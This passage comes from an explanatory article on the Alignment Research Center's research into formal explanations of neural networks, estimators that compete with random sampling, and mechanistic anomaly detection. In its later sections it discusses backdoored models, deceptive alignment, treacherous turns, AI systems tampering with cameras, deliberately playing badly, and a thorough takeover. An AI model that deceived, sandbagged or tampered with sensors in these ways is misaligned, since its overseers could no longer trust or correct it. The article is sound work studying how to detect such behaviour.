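The principle does not cover every unusual fact. Hilton of ARC notes that if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that ought to occur 1% of the time, we should expect about 10 occurrences among the 1,024 possibilities of that kind. An explanation is needed only when coincidences are much more frequent than this calculation predicts.

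So far no one has proved or refuted the conjecture, though it has led to further conjectures. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) restates it for wide neural networks with random weights, which are closer to what ARC cares about, and takes no position on whether it is true.

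A theorist who worked at ARC until January 2025 regards the Hadamard conjecture as a worrying test case for the informal principle. The conjecture states that, for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with +1s and −1s so that every two rows are perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. If the conjecture is true, ARC has to believe that such an argument exists and that everyone has missed it.

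### Learning the explanation during training

ARC argues that finding an explanation, if one exists, need not take too much computation, because one can search for it while training the network. Suppose a behaviour of a network with 175 billion parameters has an explanation with no more parameters than the network. If training were a blind search through possible networks, a blind search through possible explanations would take no longer. For the argument to work when training improves the network in small steps, each step must require only an equally small change to the explanation. ARC thinks that if the argument works for such a search, it very plausibly extends to gradient descent, the method developers use.

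The assumption that explanations are no larger than models fails in some cases. The game of life is a simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die according to a few simple rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can produce regularities far from where they started. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, while the pattern that explains a regularity might involve 250 cells. But a pattern can explain a common regularity only if it often appears by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation spends on random cells should find it too. ARC's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. ARC had neither a proof of this nor a clear counterexample.

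In its 2024 post, ARC suggested that such a search might start with a general explanation with free parameters and adjust them to minimise total surprise as the network trains. Adjusting them alongside training should also let the explanation account for how training produced any backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered only by a special input.

ARC sees some value in the plan even if the search fails, because a formal score makes "explain this network" a well-defined problem and lets interpretability researchers measure progress. Failure might also point to a deeper difficulty in detecting tampering. If a system protects people in some of its plans and tampers with the cameras in others, and no efficient search can find what distinguishes the two, then even a perfectly labelled set of examples might not be enough to train a detector for tampering.

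### Deciding what to leave unexplained

The former ARC theorist objected in 2025 that nobody knows how to direct the search to what matters. A language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact about the world, and nothing inside the network explains why the fact is true. An explanation has to be able to assume such regularities without explaining them. But if it also assumes that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, we can't use it to tell whether the model is only pretending.

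A score that rewards deeper explanations causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model has separately learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting the two. Deriving both from gravity would be a better explanation by most standards, but the model never learned about gravity. The search for explanations could use far more computation on such discoveries than training did, and run out before it found any deception in the model. The theorist called this problem capacity allocation and knew of no solution. ARC had hoped to work backwards from a catastrophe detector to the relevant parts of the model, but had no method for this.

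One answer is that training already solves a similar problem. Lowering the loss somehow determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives, without anyone specifying this. The theorist replied that explanation is harder because it must cover deception even where deception contributes nothing to the model's performance, while ignoring the many other details that also contribute nothing.

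In 2026 someone who had recently returned to ARC answered that the plan no longer needs capacity allocation of this kind. ARC now has in mind a family of estimators G_m(Y | π) instead of a single estimator, where m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, a single π of about the same size should be enough to answer typical questions. Very specific questions should need only a little extra advice. Estimators with larger budgets compute the unstructured details, so π does not have to contain them, and nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation.

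Under this plan, the only permitted assumptions are facts about the data, preferably simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well does not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. The apples and the Moon would presumably enter as two separate facts, since the aim is to record roughly what the model has learned about the world and no more.

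The reply removes one version of the objection by making the plan more ambitious, as its author acknowledges. ARC must now explain everything a network computes. For example, it must estimate how much losing a queen lowers the network's chance of winning at chess, and do so more accurately than playing out games would. Somebody must also still choose which facts about the data to record with limited capacity, and the reply suggests a direction for this but no method. But the new plan is easier to refute than the old one. If ARC cannot explain networks that work in a fully specified environment, such as a Python interpreter, it can no longer blame brute facts about the world.

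## Comparing the explanation with random sampling

Anyone who can run a network can estimate its average output without an explanation, by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. Since 2025, ARC's most important requirement has been that an estimator given a suitable explanation should be at least as accurate as this random sampling when both use the same amount of computation.

### What sampling achieves

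If we run a network on k independent random inputs and average the outputs, the mean squared error of the average is σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of a single output. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many inputs. The formula holds whatever the network's structure, and we can estimate σ², and therefore the error, from the same outputs.

Rare events are much harder to estimate by sampling. If the output is 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, then σ² is about p, and the typical relative error is about 1/√(pk). Getting within about 10% takes 100/p inputs, which is 100 billion when p is one in a billion. With only a million inputs, there is a 99.9% chance that the event never occurs and the estimate is 0. If it does occur, the estimate is at least one in a million, which is at least a thousand times too high. When k is below about 1/p, always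 guessing 0 has a lower mean squared error than sampling, p² rather than about p/k.

### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC turns the requirement into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ be the network with architecture M and weights θ. It takes a context c, which sets the question, and an input x, over which we average. For example, if two chess programs play each other, c could be a position and x the random choices in the rest of the game. The average over x would then be the chance that the first program wins from that position.

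The principle has three layers:

- For every architecture M there is an estimator G_M such that
- for every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π, with a length at most proportional to that of θ, such that
- for every tolerance ε > 0, G_M(θ, π, c, ε) is mechanistic, takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run M_θ on 1/ε² inputs, and satisfies

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

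The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over random contexts. The right side is the expected squared error from averaging k = 1/ε² random samples, which is σ²/k.

The order of these layers matters. The estimator comes before the weights, so one algorithm has to work for every network of that architecture. The explanation comes before the tolerance and doesn't depend on the context, so a single π has to work for every question and every level of accuracy.

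ARC added the context c because without it π could just state the answer. A 30-bit context allows about a billion questions, and an explanation for a network with a million weights has no room for a billion answers. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, since c might encode an arbitrary program, and π can't contain advice about that program because π doesn't depend on c.

ARC has a practical and a philosophical reason for limiting the length of π. It wants to learn π while the network trains, so updating π has to be about as quick as updating θ. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence, of the kind Gowers's principle rules out, for an object to contain much more structure than its size.

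### What counts as mechanistic

If the principle omitted the word "mechanistic", random sampling would satisfy it with an empty explanation. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but the working rule in its 2026 overview is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

Suppose an argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with n-bit inputs, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred known outputs and keeps 0 for the rest, just as it would keep 4.5 for each unseen digit after a run of 9s. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator should return 1 only when it has that explanation.

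The mechanistic estimator has an advantage over sampling when there is no pattern to find. In ARC's example, the task is to estimate the average value of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number's value is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose the values of a thousand random numbers add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and returns 0.04. The mechanistic estimator treats the other values as unrelated and averaging 0, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to 0, and a thousand coin tosses scored +1 or −1 could easily total 40 by chance.

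A mechanistic estimator may examine randomly chosen cases, but it may not generalise from them. ARC applies this rule inside the network as well. If two units are correlated on a hundred inputs, the estimator can't treat them as correlated in general. Otherwise, someone could satisfy the rule for the network as a whole by generalising from samples of its parts instead.

### Why only match it?

ARC argues for the principle by saying that any result too large to be due to chance has a reason that an explanation can include. Suppose independence arguments predict that a logic circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. One possible reason is that different gates share inputs, which an explanation can include without anyone running the circuit.

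Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no further reason. An explanation can still include the fact that the other ninety bits don't matter, which lets the estimator check all 1,024 cases.

With time to compute only 512 outputs, the estimator uses those and presumes an average of 1/2 for the rest. Over random circuits of this kind, its mean squared error would be about 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. This fourfold advantage is the smallest at any budget up to 1,024. With less time, the estimate depends mostly on the presumed 1/2, and with more time it approaches the exact answer. Because of such intermediate cases, ARC conjectures only that an estimator can match sampling in general. ARC hopes that an algorithm good enough to match sampling everywhere will do much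 better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### What the principle adds and what it leaves aside

The matching sampling principle tests estimates against the truth, for a stated amount of computation. The estimator that predicted 7s among the unseen digits satisfied iterated estimation, but it would fail this test, because a modest sample of digits shows that their average is near 4.5.

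The principle doesn't require linearity, respect for proofs or an estimator that can predict its own estimates. It also avoids the problem of merging explanations, because there is only one. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues called cumulant propagation inadequate because it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square. The same method has produced ARC's best result by the new standard.

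The explanation, π, could also still contain selective evidence. The principle is that a good explanation exists, and it doesn't cover what the estimator should do with a bad one. ARC doesn't ask the estimator to check π, because a trusted algorithm would produce it during training. If π also had to be verifiable, ARC would allow the estimator |θ| times as much time, where |θ| is the size of the network, but it doesn't think this would be feasible in practice.

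Matching the accuracy of random sampling is too weak a requirement for rare events. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is below 1/k in every context. An estimator that always returns 0 has a lower squared error than k random samples, so it meets the accuracy condition for a budget of k samples but gives no warning. The safety case therefore depends on beating sampling and on measuring the error relative to the probability itself.

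### Networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tests the idea on networks with L hidden layers of n units each. The weights come from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the task is to estimate the average of each output over standard normal inputs. In terms of the matching sampling principle, the random weights are the context c, and the explanation is empty. ARC's algorithm averages over inputs for one particular network, whereas much of the existing theory of wide networks averages over possible weights for a fixed input.

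The algorithm is cumulant propagation up to a chosen order K, with two changes from the 2022 version. The first extends the separate treatment of variances, described earlier, to higher cumulants in which a unit appears more than once. The algorithm computes these cumulants from powers of the activation function, such as the square of the ReLU.

The other change is that when K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number from the next order up, a sum of the cumulants in which units appear in pairs. For K = 1, this number is the total variance of the layer.

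With both changes, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, so for K = 3 doubling the network's width divides the error by eight. When ARC removed both changes, widening the network no longer reduced the error. ARC says it found these details only because it had made beating sampling its goal.

To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's best algorithm, which stores the higher cumulants in a compact form, takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is at most about 1/n². Ignoring constants, it is therefore at least n times faster than sampling. The speedup can be larger because the order of propagation, K, has to be a whole number. Again ignoring constants, third-order propagation takes as long as running n inputs and has a mean squared error of 1/n³, whereas n random samples have a mean squared error of 1/n. If the target is only slightly below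 1/n², we still need the third order, but sampling needs only about n² inputs, so the speedup is only a factor of n.

The proof covers polynomial activation functions and treats the depth as fixed. The evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. ARC tested five random networks at each size and obtained the true averages from about 17 billion samples. The table gives the results at width 256, with both methods using the same number of arithmetic operations.

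| Hidden layers | ARC's best algorithms compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | exact |
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Because the mean squared error of sampling falls as 1/k, "100 times better" can mean either a hundredth of the error with the same compute or the same error with a hundredth of the compute. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spreads the sampled inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

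### Rare outputs

Rare outputs are the main reason for wanting to beat random sampling, and ARC's researchers first studied them in language models. *Low probability estimation* describes experiments from Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's 2024 study, which used transformers with one to four layers. Importance sampling did best. It favours inputs that make the rare output more likely, then gives them less weight to compensate, so an input drawn a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much. Quadratic logit decomposition, the best-known method that analysed the model's internals, did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

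Hilton still thought analysing the internals was more promising. His example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the abnormal behaviour, and the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs may not show where to look.

The 2026 paper returned to the problem with random networks of width 256. ARC replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, which made the average output a small probability. It then compared third-order cumulant propagation with 5,695 random samples, which took about as much compute. At probabilities around 1 in 570,000, where sampling would need about a hundred times as many samples to expect a single 1, cumulant propagation's typical error was below 30% of the probability. It remained the best of the methods tested down to about 1 in 50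 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing 0.

ARC also used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input, then applied its own formula to the last step. This hybrid came second, so much of the benefit comes from extrapolating into the tail, and propagating the cumulants mechanistically adds to it. However, ARC's comparison did not include importance sampling, which did best in the language models, so it is unclear whether the algorithm beats the strongest method that only runs the network.

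### Training on the estimate

A training process that relies on samples can't correct a dangerous behaviour that never occurs in them. ARC proposes instead to adjust the weights to lower a mechanistic estimate of the loss, and this loss could include the probability of such a behaviour.

As a first test, ARC trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. It treated the two as one larger network with a shared input, and used covariance propagation to estimate the average squared difference between their outputs. The smaller network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on 36 random inputs per step.

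ARC suggests two reasons. ARC's accuracy guarantees apply only to random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random once training begins. The mechanistic estimate may also be wrong in the same direction at every step, whereas sampling errors vary and partly cancel. This also matters for safety, because training could exploit a consistent error in the estimate instead of reducing the real loss.

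### Where sampling still wins

Depth is the clearest weakness of cumulant propagation. ARC conjectures that the method's mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. If so, doubling the depth L at K = 3 could make the error eight times larger. The compact version would also need roughly four times as much compute, whereas sampling would need only twice as much and its error would stay the same.

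Sampling also does better on narrow networks. Taking more samples reduces its expected error, whereas raising the order K of cumulant propagation can make the estimate worse. Cumulant propagation also gives no margin of error. ARC's guarantee covers the average error over random weights, so the error on a particular network can be much larger without any sign of it.

ARC's algorithms compare less favourably with sampling on actual running time than on the number of operations. On current graphics processors, they still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but often lose to it in deeper ones. They spend most of their time on a small share of the operations, which ARC's code handles inefficiently. ARC expects better code to fix this.

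In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and predict the average output of every hidden unit. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says in *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* that they may sample, analyse the weights or combine the two. A winning entry therefore need not be mechanistic.

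The networks in the first phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announces networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, falls from 1/8 to 1/64, which should help cumulant propagation a great deal. In both phases the budget is enough for about 65,000 random samples.

### From random to trained weights

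Every network starts with random weights, so ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to show how the explanation should change each time training adjusts the weights. This is the goal of the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, under which every training algorithm T should have an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. E receives the same random choices as T and produces an explanation good enough to match sampling, on average over those choices. If E took as long as T, training and explaining a network would take twice the computing time of training alone, an increase ARC would consider small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

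Explaining a finished network from its weights alone may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can extract anything from the code beyond what the program does. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient method could work out from them how the network produces its behaviour. An algorithm that follows the training, however, could record each piece of structure as it appears.

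ARC's best guess is that the explanation should be some kind of compression. A trained network is very unusual among all possible networks, but it might be typical of a more structured distribution of weights. If the explanation describes that distribution, an estimator that works for typical networks might work for the trained network too.

ARC's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning method could reproduce its weights, but would take a very long time to run. ARC suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. ARC has found a problem with the simplest form of this idea. If a network begins by applying a function to its weights that nobody can reverse, we may need to compress the function's output rather than the weights.

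ARC has made most progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Dropping high-order cumulants doesn't work there, so the explanation lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The coefficients fit within the length limit as long as the estimator competes with fewer samples than there are hidden units. An algorithm could probably learn them during training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients, which in late 2025 ARC could do efficiently only in some cases.

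There is no comparable result for fully trained networks. ARC's June 2026 overview says that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. A reply from ARC in the discussion below *returning to arc* says that it cannot yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone.

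Another participant claimed to have done so already, calculating an accuracy of 95.3% for a network with 432 weights. The code was private, so others couldn't check it. The claimed result also matched a random sample exactly, to six decimal places. A calculation independent of the sample would normally differ from it by chance, so the method may have only sorted the sampled errors into types.

### Criticism and current direction

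The best-known published criticism is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a former ARC theorist about how he became sceptical of the research. The posts discuss the dispute about which behaviours deserve an explanation, and predate most of the work on beating sampling.

A critic in the discussion of *returning to arc* raises a problem that would remain even if the estimates were perfect. Whether an action serves people's intentions depends on what they wanted and on the action's effects in the world, so the network's weights don't determine it. ARC proposes estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, but concedes that this would miss a takeover so thorough that an investigation found nothing. The matching sampling principle doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns how well we can estimate a quantity once somebody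 has defined it.

Another gap is how to handle realistic inputs. In simple cases, learning the input distribution from samples can be more accurate than plain sampling. Suppose a network squares its input, and the inputs are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean whose true value is 1. If we estimate the network's average output by averaging the squares of T inputs, the mean squared error is 6/T. If we use the same inputs to estimate the mean, then square it and add the known variance, the error is about 4/T. ARC has spent very little time on such problems, and real text doesn't have such a simple distribution.

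As of late September 2026, the June overview was the newest entry on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) list of posts. Paul Christiano, now back as executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and using them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

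## Applying the explanation to a single new input

Random sampling can show that a network does well on average, but not whether a good result on one new input came about in the usual way, because there is only one output to check and it looks fine. An explanation of why the network does well on average might show this, which was one of ARC's original reasons for wanting explanations.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting what a model has inferred about the world when its ordinary outputs don't reveal it. In the example, a model predicts what several cameras will record over the next hour. In the training examples the cameras show the diamond only when it is there, because they pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. On a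 new input the model also predicts pictures of the diamond, but a robber has swapped it for a fake between two frames of video. The pictures are unchanged, although the usual reason for them no longer applies. ARC calls such an input a mechanistic anomaly because the network gets a low loss on it for a different reason than the one that explains its low average loss.

### An adding network with a second route

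In its 2024 post, ARC sketches a procedure for detecting these anomalies. First, find a set of arguments Π that explains the low average loss, so that

G(average of L(x, M(x)) over D | Π)

is low. Then keep Π fixed. When the network gets a low loss on a new input x*, calculate G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π), the loss one would expect on x* from those arguments alone. If this estimate is also low, the usual reasons cover the new case. If it is high, flag the input.

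Suppose a network M receives two digits and a card, which is either blank or has a number on it. M should output the sum of the digits. It contains an adder and a switch. The switch passes on the adder's result if the card is blank, and the card's number otherwise. In the original distribution D, the digits are random and the card is always blank. The loss is the squared error, so M's average loss on D is 0.

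Without arguments, G treats M's output as unrelated to the correct sum. Let its default for the output be the sum of two random digits, which has mean 9 and variance 16.5. The correct sum has the same mean and variance, so the estimated average loss is 16.5 + 16.5 = 33. Now let Π contain two arguments: the adder's result always equals the sum of the digits, and the switch passes on that result when the card is blank. The estimate falls to 0. For new inputs with the digits 3 and 4, the procedure gives these results:

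| Card | M's output | Actual loss | Loss estimated from Π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 7 | 0 | 0 | usual reason |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 20.5 | flagged |
| 12 | 12 | 25 | 20.5 | ordinary error |

Π doesn't cover what the switch does when there is a number on the card, so G uses its default. The expected squared distance from 7 is then (9 − 7)² + 16.5 = 20.5. In the second row, M has copied the right answer instead of working it out. The third row needs no anomaly detector, because the loss itself reveals the mistake. In ARC's more realistic example, a financial assistant has a low loss on D because it makes good decisions, and a low loss on x* because it launders money in a way that the loss function misses.

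### What the procedure asks of an estimator

The estimator must not run the network. If G ran M on the input with 7 on the card, it would find the correct output and estimate a loss of 0, and it would miss every other anomaly in the same way. Detecting anomalies therefore depends on the earlier rule that an estimator should not calculate even 2 · 2 until an argument contains the calculation. Nobody may add a record of M's computation on x* to Π either, because that record would prove that the loss is 0, and respect for proofs would force the estimate down to 0.

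ARC's newer estimators, which compete with random sampling, have no such restriction. They receive the network's weights and enough computing time to run it many times, so they could run it on x*. Beating sampling at estimating averages is therefore not enough to produce an anomaly detector.

Linearity also ensures that the estimates for single inputs are consistent with the estimates for averages. The average loss is the average of the losses on individual inputs, so with the same Π, the estimate of the average loss must equal the average of the estimates for individual inputs. In the example without arguments, the estimate for two digits with sum s is (9 − s)² + 16.5, and these estimates do average 33 over D.

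This link limits false alarms on inputs from D. Suppose an imperfect explanation brings the estimated average loss down to 0.5, and the detector flags any input with an estimate of 10 or more. If no individual estimate is negative, the detector can flag at most 5% of inputs from D, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.5. But estimates for single inputs can be negative, like the −1/4 for the AND circuit, and these can offset high ones. The 5% limit also doesn't cover inputs from outside D, where the detector matters most.

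Finally, Π must leave out reasons that never applied on D. Suppose we add a third argument, that the switch passes on the number on the card whenever there is one. This argument is true, and adding it leaves the estimated average loss on D at 0. But it also lowers the estimate for the input with 7 on the card from 20.5 to 0, so the detector no longer flags that input.

Surprise accounting would reject the third argument, because it makes the explanation longer without explaining anything more about D. But surprise accounting won't always rule out such arguments, since a broad rule can be shorter than a restricted one. For example, a short argument that M outputs whatever number the marker will accept, if one exists, would cover both adding and copying. ARC's current plan makes the problem harder, because its goal is a single π that captures all the structure a network has learned. For M,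 that would include what the switch does with the card. Using such a π to detect anomalies would first require separating the parts that operate on D from the rest.

### Predicting a slow network from a fast one

A related use, which ARC calls safe distillation, starts with two networks that do the same task. People trust the slow network s to behave well on unfamiliar inputs. The fast network f gives answers similar to those of s on D, but nobody trusts it on other inputs. The aim is to find out what s would answer on a new input without running s.

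Here Π has to explain why the two networks agree, so it must make the estimated average of ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² over D low. The estimator then calculates

G(s(x*) | Π, record of f's computation on x*).

The record is allowed in this case because the question is about s, which nobody has run.

Let f be the adding network, and let s be a network that counts up one step at a time and ignores the card. Π shows that the count in s and the adder in f both end at the sum of the digits, and that f outputs this sum when the card is blank. On the digits 3 and 4 with 12 on the card, f outputs 12, but the record shows a 7 in its adder. G therefore estimates that s would answer 7, which reveals the error and gives the correct answer. With 7 on the card, G also returns 7, which matches f's output. Since a problem here means a disagreement between f and s, there is nothing to report, although the earlier procedure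 would flag the copying.

The method depends on f still doing the addition. If f skipped the adder whenever the card had a number on it, the record would contain no 7, and G would use its default of 9. ARC suggests a similar shortcut for rare outputs, which would use the record of M's computation to help estimate whether a slow catastrophe detector would return 1.

### Routes that no efficient test can separate

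In the adding network the two routes run through different parts, so they are easy to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for cases where this might be impossible, and its hardest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random whole number a below n and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes and almost every other number fails, but the Carmichael numbers pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. A prime meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself.

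A network might learn the Fermat test for primality when nobody knows a better test. If we then used it to search for a prime with another property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, we might get a Carmichael number and have no way to notice. Similarly, a model that predicts camera images could fail to distinguish real diamonds from faked ones, and we would have no way to tell which we had.

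Mathematicians found better tests for primes only in the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive one automatically from the Fermat test. ARC knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms have no efficient test to tell them apart, but it gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If none is, interpretability fails for the same reason, because understanding the mechanisms would not provide the missing test. One fallback is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task is easier than tampering with them.

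### Detectors built from activations

In its 2022 post, ARC proposed backdoor attacks as a first experimental test. Researchers would train a network to do a task on clean data and to output large numbers on a second, "backdoor" set of inputs. The detector gets the clean data and must recognise when the backdoor caused a large output. This should be much easier than searching a network for an unknown backdoor, because the detector sees the input that triggers it. In the harder version, the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

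ARC also suggested less artificial tests. A character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the language model hasn't learned the answer, or because the model predicts that the character will lie. In the Game of Life, two sensors might fire exactly 200 steps apart because one glider passed both, or because two gliders happened to arrive with that timing.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on language models whose answers depend on a factor that their supervisor doesn't know about. The researchers trained detectors on the models' internal features in one environment, then used them to flag anomalous inputs in a substantially different test environment. They tried many kinds of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated the anomalies well on some tasks, but none was reliable on every task.

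These detectors are far from the estimator ARC has in mind, because they record what the activations usually look like but contain no argument for why the loss is low. Applied to the adding network, one would probably catch the copied 7, because the card had always been blank before. It would probably also flag a card with a smudge that doesn't affect the switch. ARC points out that a network may handle a strange input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in a strange way. *MAD Agenda*, an outside researcher's outline of the problem, likewise warns against confusing mechanistic anomalies with inputs that are merely unlike the training data. Even a perfect detection rate in experiments of this kind would show only that the anomalies can be detected from the activations. ARC's theoretical work in 2022 was closer to the real task, since it tried to detect backdoors in the special case where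 covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance of a network's output on the training set.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, the former ARC theorist who raised the problem of capacity allocation, doubts that tampering can be distinguished from harmless novelty. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the training examples. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, so the diamond stays in place. It is hard to see why this defence should count as the usual reason the diamond appears safe when a tampered camera does not.

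The adding network has the same problem. Suppose somebody writes the digits as words, and M has a part that converts the words to digits and passes them to the adder. Given "three" and "four", M uses the adder to output 7. But Π doesn't cover the conversion, so G estimates a loss of 20.5, the same as for the copied answer.

ARC accepts that a detector based only on examples will raise some false alarms. Matolcsi expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expect them only in stranger situations. He doubts that this disagreement means much while no algorithm exists.

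ARC's proposed remedy relies on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If we delete half of an honest guard's actions, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras still agree with one another. If we delete half of a tamperer's actions, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. A model that could predict the results of incomplete plans might therefore expose tampering. Matolcsi likes the idea but doesn't see how it follows from formal explanations, and he finds several gaps in it:

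- Twenty actions already have about a million subsets, though he expects that an efficient search could cope.
- A system that hires people to do the tampering may leave no contradiction when we delete part of its plan. ARC hopes to delete parts of the explanation instead, but Matolcsi can't tell what the cameras would show if we deleted "gravity is constant".
- An honest guard may have to protect the cameras from a robber who is also tampering. Deleting half of its actions leaves half the cameras exposed, so the guard looks guilty. He reports that ARC acknowledges this case and has no solution.

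Anomaly detection might also warn of what Filan (2023) calls treacherous turns, when a system that has behaved well suddenly acts against the people relying on it. Matolcsi worries that it could miss them, because a system that always does whatever will bring it power has the same reason for behaving well in training and for betraying people later. In a 2022 post, ARC proposed a partial answer, which was to look at what makes the outputs vary. In training, they vary with the system's beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas in a betrayal they vary with its strategy. This suggests a way to distinguish betrayal from normal behaviour, but Matolcsi notes that the training data may already contain small acts of subversion, in which case the strategy would be part of the normal variation.

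He is just as pessimistic about safe distillation. A strong chess network often picks the same move as an exhaustive search, but he can't imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to parts of a search that takes exponential time. The correspondence is easy to find in the adding example because both networks hold the same sum. If the slow network can search the web, an explanation of why the two networks agree must also include facts about the web's contents.

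An ARC researcher replied that false alarms and reliance on facts about the world were among the biggest objections. The researcher also defended anomaly detection as a proof of concept for formal explanations, saying these would probably be useful for something even if this plan changed. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic application can avoid facts about the world, because realistic models learn from real data.

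ARC's June 2026 overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. According to the overview, this method would solve both deceptive alignment (a model feigning good behaviour to avoid correction) and reward hacking (scoring well in ways nobody intended). But nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold while ARC first tries to explain low loss.

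In the discussion below *returning to arc*, ARC describes a way to judge single cases without asking about reasons. If a chess program sometimes decides not to play well, the estimator would never report this, but it would estimate a lower chance of winning in those games. This works when people can define the outcome, as they can for a win at chess. The diamond's presence is harder to define, because the cameras show only its effects. ARC would like to define it as the property that normally causes the camera observations, but admits that this is "far from a complete story".

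## Judging current interpretability methods by these tests

Most interpretability researchers are not trying to build anything like ARC's estimator. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. It would be unfair to fault a method for not doing what it wasn't designed to do. But we can still check whether its output lets us predict a number we haven't already measured, such as the network's average loss, and whether that prediction would pass the tests in the earlier sections.

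### Attribution and ablation

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one particular output. Ablation removes a component, often by setting it to 0, and measures how much the output changes.

Let y = max(a, b) with a = b = 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves y at 1, because the other is still 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0. The two single effects add up to 0, but the joint effect is 1.

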